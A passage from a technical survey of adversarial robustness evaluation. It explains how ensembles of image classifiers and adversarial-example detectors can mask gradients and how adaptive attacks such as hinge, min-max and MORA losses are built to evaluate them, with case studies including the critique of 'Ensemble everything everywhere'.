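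They then randomised the cutoff that turns grey pixels black or white, which cut the lowest of the three success rates from 24% to 7.6%. An attack on three cutoffs at once raised it to 28.5%, above the 24% that the original attack had achieved against the fixed cutoff. The new attack changed the images even more, but neither attack limited the size of the change, so the original had evidently missed some adversarial examples. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that even standard attacks bypass the combined detector with little visible distortion if the attacker increases their strength, plausibly because more confident mistakes are more likely to survive the simplifications.

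### A committee of specialists

He and colleagues also attacked an ensemble by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, which has one general classifier for all the classes and up to two specialists per class. One specialist covers the labels that attacks most often confuse with that class, and the other covers the remaining labels. If the general classifier picks a class and every specialist that covers it agrees, the system averages their outputs. If any of them disagrees, the system averages the outputs of all the classifiers, which should give a low confidence, so the system can reject the image.

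The attack adds up the losses of the general classifier and every specialist that covers the target class. On MNIST it succeeded on every image, even though He and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the ensemble classified the adversarial image more confidently than an average clean one. The mean distance from the original image was 3.87, 6% more than the 3.65 for targeted attacks on the general classifier at similar confidence. The mean was only 3.06 for targets that the original class was often confused with, where the specialists should have helped most.

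The first version of the paper reported an increase of 81%. That figure matches the increase from 1.38, for untargeted attacks on an undefended network, to 2.50, for targeted attacks on the ensemble. Most of the apparent benefit probably came from comparing a harder attack with an easier one.

### Three unrelated detectors

The components of those two ensembles were designed to work together. For the last test, He and colleagues combined three detectors that were not: Gong and colleagues' second network on the image, Metzen and colleagues' network on the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman and colleagues' density detector. The ensemble rejects an image if any of the three does. To attack it, He and colleagues took the largest of the three scores,

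D(x) = max( D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x) )

and put it into Carlini and Wagner's function G. With scores of −2, +0.4 and −1, the maximum is +0.4 and the ensemble rejects the image. The maximum is negative only when all three detectors accept.

The gradient of a maximum comes only from the largest score, so each attack step targets one detector and ignores its effect on the other two. An objective that includes every detector might succeed with a smaller change. Even with the maximum, the mean distance on CIFAR-10 rose by only about 60%, from 0.11 without a detector to 0.18 with all three. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.18 changes each colour value by less than 1 on the 0–255 scale.

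He and colleagues conclude that fooling the ensemble requires little more distortion than fooling its strongest member, but they give no distances for the single detectors on this network. On a different network, Carlini and Wagner had measured a 34% increase in distortion for Metzen and colleagues' detector alone, so the combination probably did make the attack somewhat harder. He and colleagues also don't report how many clean images the ensemble rejects. Carlini and Wagner's copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector had a false positive rate of 28%, and an ensemble that rejects every image flagged by any member rejects at least as many clean images as each member does alone.

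To explain the small gain, He and colleagues made adversarial images against each detector separately and tested them on the other two. Each row below gives the detector they attacked, and each column gives the share of those images that also fooled another detector.

| Images made against | Fool Gong | Fool Metzen | Fool Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
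| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

In practice, only two of the ensemble's detectors are useful. The third, the density detector, adds almost nothing because at least 92% of the images made against either of the others also pass it. Only about a fifth of the images made against the density detector fool the other two. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that even static attacks on CIFAR-10 usually produced images with a higher density than the clean originals.

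Those two detectors share some of their errors. If their errors were independent, images made against Gong and colleagues' detector would evade Metzen and colleagues' no more often than other adversarial images do. Metzen and colleagues' detector missed 19% of static attacks in Carlini and Wagner's tests. It missed 18% of images made against the density detector, but 43% of those made against Gong and colleagues' detector. The two papers trained separate copies of the detector, so this comparison is approximate.

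Transfer makes the attacker's task easier but isn't necessary. The figures in the table are for images made without trying to fool the other detectors, whereas the joint attack searches for images that fool all three. Two detectors could show no transfer and still both accept some adversarial image within the budget. The first version of the paper said that combining weak defences does not "significantly" improve robustness, while the published version concludes only that it does not "automatically" do so.

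### Do detectors miss the same images?

Later measurements of shared errors mostly use static attacks or related kinds of detector. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives evidence for combining detectors. Its detector compares a classifier with a second network trained by a different method, and most images that fooled the classifier did not fool the second network in a way that would evade the detector. But the attacker targeted only the classifier, so the result does not show how often an attack on both networks would succeed.

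More detectors don't always add new information. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) combines signals from three layers of a model that links images with text. In one test on medical images, the best pair of layers caught 90% of adversarial images. All three together also caught 90%, with slightly fewer false alarms. Another pair caught 79%, so the choice of layers mattered more than their number.

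Tests on detectors of AI-generated images give more direct evidence of shared weaknesses. *RAID* (2025) attacked seven such detectors one at a time and tested the altered images on the other six. The attacks transferred mostly between detectors built on the same type of network. Among the detectors built on CLIP, a widely used pretrained image model, at least 77.6% of the images made against one also fooled another. An ensemble of such detectors would therefore have far fewer independent members than its size suggests.

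Mixing different kinds of detector should reduce the overlap between their weaknesses, but may not remove it. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) studies detectors that rebuild an image with a generative model and measure the error. Attacks on one such detector transferred to others even when the attacker knew neither their training data nor their method. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether these attacks exploit weaknesses specific to one model or shared by many detectors. It compares 240,000 altered images across detectors with different architectures and training data.

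## How ensembles mask their gradients

Combining models can prevent a gradient-based attack from finding adversarial examples, even if each model has useful gradients. The members' gradients can cancel, a hard vote has zero gradient almost everywhere, repeated sigmoids and logarithms lose numerical precision, and randomly selecting members makes the gradient noisy. The published cases below are all ensembles of classifiers. Detectors can have the same problems, but whether a failed attack is evidence of robustness depends on the rule that combines them.

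### When members' gradients cancel

Suppose a defence picks one of two classifiers at random for every image, and each gives a positive score when its label is correct. The attacker can change one pixel by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and the scores are

f₁ = 1 + 2δ

f₂ = 1 − 2δ

At the clean image, δ = 0, both scores are 1 and their slopes are +2 and −2. The average slope is zero, so PGD on the average loss stays at δ = 0. But δ = −1 lowers f₁ to −1, which makes the defence mislabel the image half the time.

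A random start solves this case, because the attack then moves towards whichever classifier is closer to a mistake. It does not solve the next one, in which the attacker can change two pixels by a total L2 distance of 1:

f₁ = 0.9 + δ₁

f₂ = 0.9 + δ₂

The change (−1, 0) gives scores of −0.1 and 0.9, so it fools the first classifier. An attack that maximises the average cross-entropy instead ends at about (−0.71, −0.71), where both scores are 0.19 and both labels are still correct. The average loss is 0.60 there and only 0.54 at (−1, 0), so even an attack that maximises it perfectly would miss the adversarial example.

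Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that whenever a defence picks linear classifiers at random, PGD on the average loss can fail to fool any of them even when fooling one is possible. This is because the attack behaves as if it were targeting a single classifier whose weights are a mixture of the members' weights, and the ensemble may not contain such a classifier.

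Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same problem in neural networks. A defence by Pinot and colleagues trains a second network on adversarial examples made against the first, and uses the first for about 90% of images. With small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the pair had 61.1% accuracy under PGD on the average loss, compared with 45.7% for the first network alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag used an attack that moves towards each member's nearest class boundary in turn. This reduced the pair's accuracy to 40.7%, so adding the second network had made the defence weaker than the first network alone.

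More computation did not help the averaged attack, which left accuracy at 63.0% with ten random restarts, slightly above the original 61.1%. The restarts find images with a higher average loss, but as in the two-pixel example, a higher loss need not mean more mistakes. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a stronger variant that averages the members' probabilities before computing the loss. In the two-pixel example, this variant would also end at (−0.71, −0.71).

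Gradients can cancel without masking anything. If the defence averages the two scores instead of picking a classifier at random, the average is always 1 in the one-pixel example and never falls below 0.19 in the two-pixel example. The attack fails because there is no adversarial example to find. Cancellation hides adversarial examples only when an attacker can benefit from fooling some of the members.

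Some defences encourage this conflict. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) uses the cosine similarity of the members' gradients to measure how far their weaknesses overlap, and trains the members to reduce that similarity. This should make adversarial images less likely to transfer between members, but it also makes the average gradient a poorer guide to any one member. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that such training can artificially raise measured robustness when the defence picks members at random.

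They also tested three networks from DVERGE, a method that trains ensemble members to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the images made against another, but none of those made against itself. When the defence picked one of the three at random, accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack.

The noise from random selection is easier to deal with than the cancellation. EOT averages out the noise, and if the ensemble has only a few members, the attacker can compute the exact average, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did. Averaging does not remove the cancellation.

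Averaging can also waste the perturbation budget on members that the attack has already fooled. For linear classifiers, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) shows that the gradient of the averaged model is the same weighted sum of the members' weights whether or not a given member is already wrong. A fooled member therefore continues to influence the direction of the attack.

### Votes without a slope

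EMPIR, a 2020 defence by Sen and colleagues, takes a majority vote among three networks. On CIFAR-10, one network uses ordinary numerical precision. The other two store each activation in 2 bits, which allows only four values. One of these stores its weights in 4 bits and the other in 2. Both the vote and the rounding have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The designers' code already used a substitute gradient for the rounding, as BPDA does.

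Tramèr and colleagues replaced the vote with the average of the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). The defence's designers had reported 13.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1, using 40 steps. Their attack allowed larger perturbations but left accuracy higher, so it had missed many adversarial examples.

The average only approximates the vote. With two classes, suppose the networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99. The vote is already wrong by two to one, but the average is 0.63, so the attack would keep going. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, the average is 0.40, so the attack would appear to have succeeded although the vote is still correct. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this mismatch but tried the simple loss first, and it worked well enough that they did not need a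 better one.

### Error-correcting codes and lost precision

Averaging probabilities creates a different problem when some members are very confident. Suppose two of three members give the correct class a probability that the computer stores as exactly 1. Their gradients are zero, so the attack follows only the third member's gradient. Even if it fools that member completely, the correct class's average probability is still about 0.67 and the label does not change.

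*Strength in Numbers* (2018) acknowledges that gradients may be masked in an ensemble that applies a softmax inside every member before averaging. The paper checks for this by removing the softmax, attacking the logits directly and doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. Mahmood and colleagues found in 2025 that confident single networks lose their gradients in the same way, but an ensemble has more places where this can happen.

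A 2019 defence by Verma and Swami shows how much difference these operations can make. It gives each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trains a separate network to predict each bit. The ensemble returns the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs. Ten classes need at least four bits, and with extra bits the ensemble can still choose the right class when some networks predict their bits wrongly.

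For example, let "cat" be 110100 and "dog" be 101010. The two codewords differ in four places. If an attack flips one of those four bits in the output for a cat, the output is one bit from "cat" and three from "dog", so the label stays the same. Flipping two of them produces a tie, and flipping three changes the label to "dog". Each network learns to divide the classes into two groups differently, so Verma and Swami hoped that an adversarial image that fooled one network would not fool the others.

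Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image the same mid-grey, so accuracy should fall to about 10%. Verma and Swami had instead cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients.

The likely cause was in the code. A sigmoid turned each network's output into a number between 0 and 1. The code then took a logarithm when combining the outputs and applied a softmax to the result. The attack's cross-entropy loss took another logarithm.

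This sequence can fail in 32-bit arithmetic. A large positive raw output saturates the sigmoid, so the gradient is zero. If the raw output is −110, the sigmoid is about 10^(−48), which rounds to 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the final sigmoids and the logarithm used to combine the networks, and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares logits. These changes reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels five times, from different random starts, and accepted any adversarial image found along the way instead of only the last one, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

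The result does not rule out error-correcting codes in general. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the architecture, encouraged more diversity between the networks and tested the new ensembles with adaptive attacks. They report that these ensembles were more robust than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, and that adversarial training designed for the codes improved robustness further.

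### Too few steps against a diverse ensemble

When an attack fails because it is weak, the failure can be mistaken for gradient masking. Another 2019 defence, by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, trains several networks together and rewards them for assigning different probabilities to the wrong classes. Given a picture of a dog, one network might rank "cat" as the next most likely label and another might rank "horse". The training loss removes the true class from each network's probabilities, scales the remaining values to unit length and measures the volume that these vectors span, which is larger when they point in more different directions.

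The strongest version had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training loss that should mask gradients, but some of the results looked odd. At ε = 0.02, the ensemble's accuracy under attack was 30.4%, slightly higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network. PGD also did worse than BIM, a nearly identical attack that starts at the clean image instead of a random point nearby.

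The attacks' settings may explain the second oddity. Each attack took ten steps of ε/10, so it could move a pixel value by at most ε in total. From the clean image, this is just enough to reach either end of the permitted range. From a random start, about half of the pixel values are more than ε away from the end they are being moved towards, so PGD cannot reach it.

The table shows how accuracy fell as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack. Each row keeps the changes above it.

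| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack along the class boundary | 5% |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0% |

Larger steps alone removed almost half of the claimed accuracy. Using more than 250 steps made no further difference, so the PGD attack had apparently converged. The second attack, by Wieland Brendel and colleagues, starts with a heavily altered image that already fools the ensemble, here with a budget of 0.15, and follows the class boundary towards the clean image.

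The images that survived PGD but not the boundary attack may indicate some masking. The evidence is weak, because Pintor and colleagues later reduced the same defence to 0% accuracy with 100 PGD steps. Most of the claimed robustness came from stopping the attack too early. The designers had also used BIM and MIM, but these attacks are so similar to PGD that all three failed for the same reason.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

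The most detailed recent case, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024, presented at a NeurIPS workshop), has several sources of masking. Its image classifier combines several versions of the input, predictions from several layers and, in its strongest form, several networks.

The defence copies a CIFAR image at four resolutions: 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels in each direction and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to the same size and gives them to one network as a single input with 12 colour channels instead of three. The paper gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. Even the smaller value is about three times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, so the gradient can differ considerably from one draw of the noise to the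 next.

The second stage uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on each layer's output and found that attacks on the final layer left most of the earlier layers' predictions almost unchanged. When an attack changed the final layer's prediction from dog to car, the earlier layers still predicted dog. They therefore combined the layers' predictions into what they call a self-ensemble. The strongest version combines three self-ensembles from separate training runs.

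The table gives their accuracy at 8/255 without adversarial training, measured with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. The last row shows the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One multi-resolution network | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Three checkpoints of that network | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| One self-ensemble | 53.1% | 46.3% |
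| Three self-ensembles | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Leaderboard's best | 73.7% | 42.7% |

A small amount of adversarial training raised the strongest version to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

The result in the second row should have raised doubts, because the three checkpoints are copies of one network saved after each of the last three passes through the training data. They should be very similar, so most images that fool one should fool the others. Yet combining them appeared to add 27 points of robustness on CIFAR-10 and 23 on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves called this somewhat surprising.

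### How CrossMax hides progress

The rule for combining predictions, called CrossMax, offers a likely explanation. Its purpose is to stop one overconfident member from deciding the label. It has three steps:

1. For each member, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its preferred class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the members' scores, or the k-th highest in a self-ensemble. The class with the highest result wins.

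Suppose three members all prefer "cat", and their logits for "dog" are lower by 2, 3 and 4. After the first step, "cat" scores 0 for every member and "dog" scores −2, −3 and −4. The second step raises the "dog" scores to 0, −1 and −2. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the ensemble correctly returns "cat".

Now suppose the attack narrows each member's gap for "dog" by 1, to 1, 2 and 3. The second step again turns the "dog" scores into 0, −1 and −2, so the final scores are the same as before, even though the attack has made progress against all three members.

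The gradient can point the wrong way. The final score for "dog" is its median minus its highest value, or −3 − (−2) = −1 in the first case. An attack can raise this score by lowering the highest value, which pushes the member closest to a mistake back towards "cat". CrossMax does not remove adversarial examples that fool every member, because if every member scored "dog" highest, it would return "dog" (unless there was an exact tie).

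The problem should be worst when the members are almost identical. The final score then depends on small differences between them, and subtracting one member's gradient from another's removes most of what the gradients share. This could explain the large apparent gain from combining three checkpoints.

CrossMax also raised the accuracy under attack of an ensemble of ten ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, the same networks had 4% accuracy without the two subtractions and 22% with both. Some of the improvement could be real, because the rule limits the influence of a single member. To find out, an evaluator could compute gradients from the plain average of the members' logits, which does not hide an attack's progress against all members at once, and test each resulting image against the full CrossMax rule.

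### Weak evidence against masking

Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave two arguments that the robustness was genuine. The first came from removing parts of CrossMax. A CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with some adversarial training had 57.8% accuracy under attack with the full rule, which here ended by taking the second-highest score for each class. Replacing that last step with an average lowered accuracy to 39.1%. They argued that if the step had been masking gradients, replacing it would have made accuracy collapse.

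This test gives little evidence about the rest of the defence. Averaging without either subtraction still left 40.6% accuracy, but every version kept the random changes to the input, which can mask gradients under any combining rule. The 57.8% is also suspiciously high. Elsewhere they report 58.9% accuracy on clean images for the same type of model, so the attack had almost no effect.

The second argument was that attacks on the defence produced changes that people could recognise. With 400 gradient steps and a limit of 128/255, an attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. Starting from plain grey, the same method produced recognisable pictures of many classes, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

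Their own experiments provide a counterexample. They also attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers, which are not robust, by building the change to the image from layers at many resolutions and adding noise and small shifts during the search. The results were again recognisable pictures, such as a geyser or a lakeside. An attack can therefore look meaningful because of how the attacker searches, even when the classifier is not robust. In the proposed defence, the resolutions, noise and shifts are part of the model, so even a simple attack's gradient passes through them.

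Even if the adversarial images that one attack finds are recognisably changed, an attack with better gradients might find others within 8/255 that still look like the original.

The reported scores also suggest that the attacks were too weak. For the three self-ensembles on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack's two gradient attacks together left 37.3% of images correctly classified. But when the evaluators fed the attacked images back into the defence, it classified 48.2% correctly, and they reported the higher figure. Measuring accuracy on fresh random draws is reasonable for a randomised defence, but the gap suggests that many adversarial images fooled the defence only under the particular noise used during the attack. An attack that averaged over more draws might have prevented this.

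### A break, an error and a correction

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. They found that its randomness and its method of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking, and they attacked it with standard adaptive techniques. The first version of their paper reported that accuracy at 8/255 fell from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

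Those results were wrong because the attack had exceeded its budget. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image produced by the one before. Within a round, the code correctly limited the change to 8/255, but it measured the change from that round's starting image instead of the original. The permitted change therefore grew with every round:

largest possible change after n rounds = n × 8/255

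In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reproduced the error and measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the limit was 160/255, enough to obscure much of the original image. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, two of the attackers, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

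The fix is to clip every step against the original image. An independent check comparing each saved final image with the original would also have caught the error. Tests for gradient masking are meant to detect attacks that are too weak, so they would not have revealed one that was too strong.

The corrected version of the paper still reports a large drop.

| Dataset | Before the adaptive attack | First version | Corrected version |
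|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 4% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 1% | 14% |

The error therefore made the attack look more successful than it was, but the attack still worked without it. The remaining 11% and 14% accuracy could be real robustness, or a stronger attack might reduce it further. Either way, the best CIFAR-100 model on the leaderboard was about three times as accurate as the defence under attack.

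Fort objected that the attackers had used a demonstration model from a public notebook. Fort tested a stronger self-ensemble, built from all 54 layers of the large network ResNet152, and limited the attack's perturbations to 8/255. In preliminary results, its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 was just over 20%, less than half of the 48% in the original paper. This is higher than the attackers' 14%, but the models and attacks differ. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robustness, so the two results do not contradict each other.

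Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. In one example, a change within 8/255 led the model to label a house as a road, and in another the model labelled the sea as a mountain. When Fort showed these images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, most people chose the same wrong labels as the model.

If people see a road in an attacked image, the original label may no longer be fair. But two selected images and a short list of options cannot show how often this happens, especially since some CIFAR-100 images are already ambiguous at their low resolution. To find out, researchers would need to show people a random sample of successful attacks alongside the clean originals and let them choose from all the classes.

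### When the members are detectors

For detectors, the effect of cancelling gradients depends on the voting rule. In the two-pixel example, suppose f₁ and f₂ are the scores of two detectors, each of which raises an alarm when its score is positive. If the defence rejects an image only when both detectors raise an alarm, the attacker can succeed with (−1, 0), which stops the first detector from raising one. An attack on the sum of the scores would end at (−0.71, −0.71), where both detectors still raise an alarm, and would make the defence look stronger than it is.

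If a flag from either detector is enough to reject the image, the attacker has to evade both. No change within the limit can do this, so this time the same attack fails because there is no adversarial example to find. An evaluator therefore has to compare the attack's loss with the ensemble's actual rejection rule before drawing conclusions from a failed attack.

Precision problems carry over directly. A defender might multiply the detectors' probabilities that an image is clean. If one detector has a logit of 40, the computer stores its probability of "adversarial" as exactly 1 and the probability of "clean" as 0. The product is then 0 whatever the other detectors report, and its logarithm is undefined. The attacker can instead compute the logarithm of the "clean" probability from the logit D:

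log(1 − sigmoid(D)) = −log(1 + e^D)

For D = 40 this is about −40, with a slope of about −1, so the attack can continue.

CrossMax is another reason to examine how an ensemble rescales its scores. Subtracting the highest score among the detectors can hide progress that the attack makes against all of them, whereas dividing a detector's score by its usual spread on clean images is harmless because that spread stays fixed during the attack.

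An error-correcting ensemble can also act as a detector by rejecting every image whose output does not match a codeword exactly. Tramèr and colleagues ask whether this would make the defence more robust. In the earlier example, an attacker would have to flip all four differing bits instead of three, and leave the other two unchanged. This rule would also cause more false alarms. If six networks each predicted their bit correctly for 97% of clean images, and their errors were independent, about 17% of clean images would have at least one wrong bit.

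Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that disagreement between layers could reveal that someone has altered an image. Their evidence comes from attacks on one layer at a time, which mostly changed the predictions of nearby layers. An attacker who knew about the detector would target many layers at once. Successful attacks on the self-ensemble do not show whether such an attack would go undetected, because the ensemble's combining rule can return a wrong label while some layers still disagree. To test layer disagreement as a detector, an attack would have to change the final label while keeping the disagreement below the detector's threshold. Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, also builds ensembles from the inner layers of ResNets, with noise added during training, but uses them to classify images more robustly.

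## Attacks built for ensembles

An attacker who faces several detectors has to combine their scores into one loss or choose which score to optimize at each step. A poor choice can end the search while some detectors still reject the image, or waste the perturbation budget on detectors that already accept it.

### Sums, maxima and hinges

Detector j raises an alarm when D_j, its score minus its threshold, is positive. Suppose a defence uses three detectors and rejects any image that sets off an alarm, and that an image has D_1 = +0.5, D_2 = −3.0 and D_3 = +0.3.

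The scores sum to −2.2, which looks like success even though two detectors still reject the image. An attack on the sum can also waste perturbation by further lowering the −3.0 score, even though that detector already accepts the image.

The maximum, which Warren He and colleagues used in 2017, is +0.5 and so has the right sign. But an attack that follows only the highest score may switch back and forth between two detectors and undo most of its progress. Suppose an image has two pixel values, detector A has score +0.50 and gradient (1, 0), and detector B has score +0.45 and gradient (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 0.1 against A changes the scores to 0.40 and 0.53. A step against B then changes them to 0.48 and 0.43, so two steps have lowered each score by only 0.02. Two steps of the same length against the average gradient would instead lower the scores to about 0.44 and 0.39.

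A sum of hinge terms follows every detector that still raises an alarm and ignores the others:

max(D₁ + m, 0) + … + max(D_J + m, 0)

With m = 0, the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8, and it reaches zero only when all J detectors accept. With a small positive m, the attack responds before an accepting detector crosses its threshold again. The attacker can add the classifier's condition as another term of the same kind, such as Carlini and Wagner's loss on the logits. The terms still need comparable units, so the attacker can divide each score by its usual spread on clean images.

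The loss also has to match the rejection rule. If the defence rejects an image only when at least two of the three detectors raise an alarm, the attacker needs the second-highest score to be negative. Lowering the +0.3 below zero would be enough, and the +0.5 would not need to change.

### Min-max attacks

A hinge treats all unmet conditions alike, even if one is much harder to meet than the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, describe an attack that adjusts the weights as it runs. For K models it solves

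minimise over δ, maximise over w:  w₁F₁(δ) + … + w_K F_K(δ) − (γ/2) · ‖w − 1/K‖²

Here δ is the change to the image, and F_i is the attack's loss against model i, which falls as the model comes closer to a mistake. The weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. Maximising over w moves weight to the models with the highest losses. Without the last term, all the weight would go to a single model, as with the maximum. Wang and colleagues note that this makes the search unstable. The last term keeps the weights closer to equal, and a larger γ strengthens this effect.

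Each iteration has two parts:

1. Keep the weights fixed and take one PGD step on the weighted loss.
2. Keep the image fixed and raise each weight in proportion to its model's loss, less the pull towards 1/K. Then shift all the weights by the same amount and set negative ones to zero, so that they add up to 1 again.

The second part needs no extra gradients of the models, so the attack costs about as much as ordinary PGD on the same ensemble.

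If the losses are the three detector scores above, γ is 3 and the step size for the weights is 0.1, one update changes equal weights to about 0.457, 0.107 and 0.437. If the scores stayed the same, the weights would settle at 0.53, 0 and 0.47, so the detector that already accepts the image would no longer influence the attack.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four MNIST classifiers. The table gives the share of images that fooled all four at once.

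| Limit on the change | Equal weights | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| 30 altered pixels | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| L1 distance of 20 | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| L2 distance of 3.0 | 69.1% | 95.3% |
| L∞ distance of 0.2 | 48.2% | 90.2% |

Under the L∞ limit, the attack with equal weights fooled two of the classifiers almost every time but left the other two with 41% and 35% accuracy. The min-max attack reduced these to 7% and 6%, while accuracy on the first two rose by less than 2 percentage points. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the joint success rate rose by an average of about 17% in relative terms.

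The same method can replace plain averaging when an attack has to work under several transformations of an image. Wang and colleagues required CIFAR-10 images to fool a classifier in six versions, including flipped, cropped and brightened ones. Adjusting the weights raised the success rate by 4 to 7 percentage points over EOT on each of four networks. This matters for detectors like BEYOND, which can detect an attack from one altered copy that keeps the right label.

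These experiments cover classifiers, all attacked with the same kind of loss. In an attack on unrelated detectors, the detector whose loss has the largest scale would get most of the weight, so rescaling matters even more than with a hinge. Wang and colleagues also prove that the search converges, but only to a point where no small change improves the objective, and some detectors may still reject the image there. The proof assumes smoothly changing gradients, which ReLU networks do not have.

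### Weights that depend on the combining rule

Concentrating on the hardest model makes sense only if the attacker has to fool every model. When an ensemble votes or averages, fooling the easier models may be enough. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) describes an attack that weights each member by how much progress against it would change the ensemble's output.

Progress here means a smaller lead for the correct class over the strongest wrong class. If the ensemble averages the members' probabilities, the weight of a member that still gives the correct label is

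s_wrong · (1 + s_correct − s_wrong) / M

where s_correct and s_wrong are its probabilities for those two classes and M is the number of members. A member that already gives a wrong label gets a weight of zero. Ignoring the division by M, a member with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 gets only about 0.02. MORA therefore works mainly on members that are close to a mistake, whereas a min-max attack would favour the more confident one.

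MORA's weights depend on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. If the ensemble averages logits, every member that is still correct has the same weight. If it takes a vote, MORA first divides the logits by 0.1, which pushes each member's highest probability close to 1. This approximates a vote while keeping a gradient.

Ignoring members that are already fooled can be a mistake when the ensemble averages probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.55, so the ensemble is correct. Lowering the 0.45 to 0.1 would reduce the average to 0.43 and change the label, even though that member was already wrong. MORA allows for this by mixing the weighted sum of the members' logits with the ensemble's own output. It tries five mixtures, from all of one to all of the other, with up to 100 steps each. It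 also divides each part by the correct class's current lead, which prevents the loss from saturating.

The attack checks the ensemble's prediction at every step and stops once the label is wrong. The step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks gradually to zero, and each step carries over part of the previous one.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 for ensembles of eight small networks that average their probabilities. PGD and MORA had 500 steps per image, and AutoAttack had up to 4,900. ADP is Tianyu Pang and colleagues' diversity defence, GAL trains members to have dissimilar gradients, and TRS also requires the loss to be smooth.

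| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| GAL | 53.4% | 37.5% | 28.7% |
| DVERGE | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| TRS | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.9% |

MORA made the largest difference on GAL, whose training pushes the members' gradients in different directions. The size of the difference depended on how the members' outputs were combined. When the eight GAL networks voted, AutoAttack left 31.4% accuracy and MORA 21.7%. When they averaged logits, the two attacks were about equal, at 30.9% and 31.5%. This suggests that much of MORA's advantage comes from bypassing the softmax or the vote. DVERGE's 55.7% was measured at less than a third of the usual 8/255 budget, so it is less impressive than it looks. Yu and colleagues report that most of the ensembles had almost no accuracy left at 0.02.

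They found that an attacker often needs to fool only a minority of the members. Fooling three of eight was usually enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two of eight when it averaged logits. When the members vote, the attacker must fool at least half, yet voting was the least robust rule for most defences. This may be because a member that is barely wrong still counts as a full vote, whereas confident members can outweigh it in an average.

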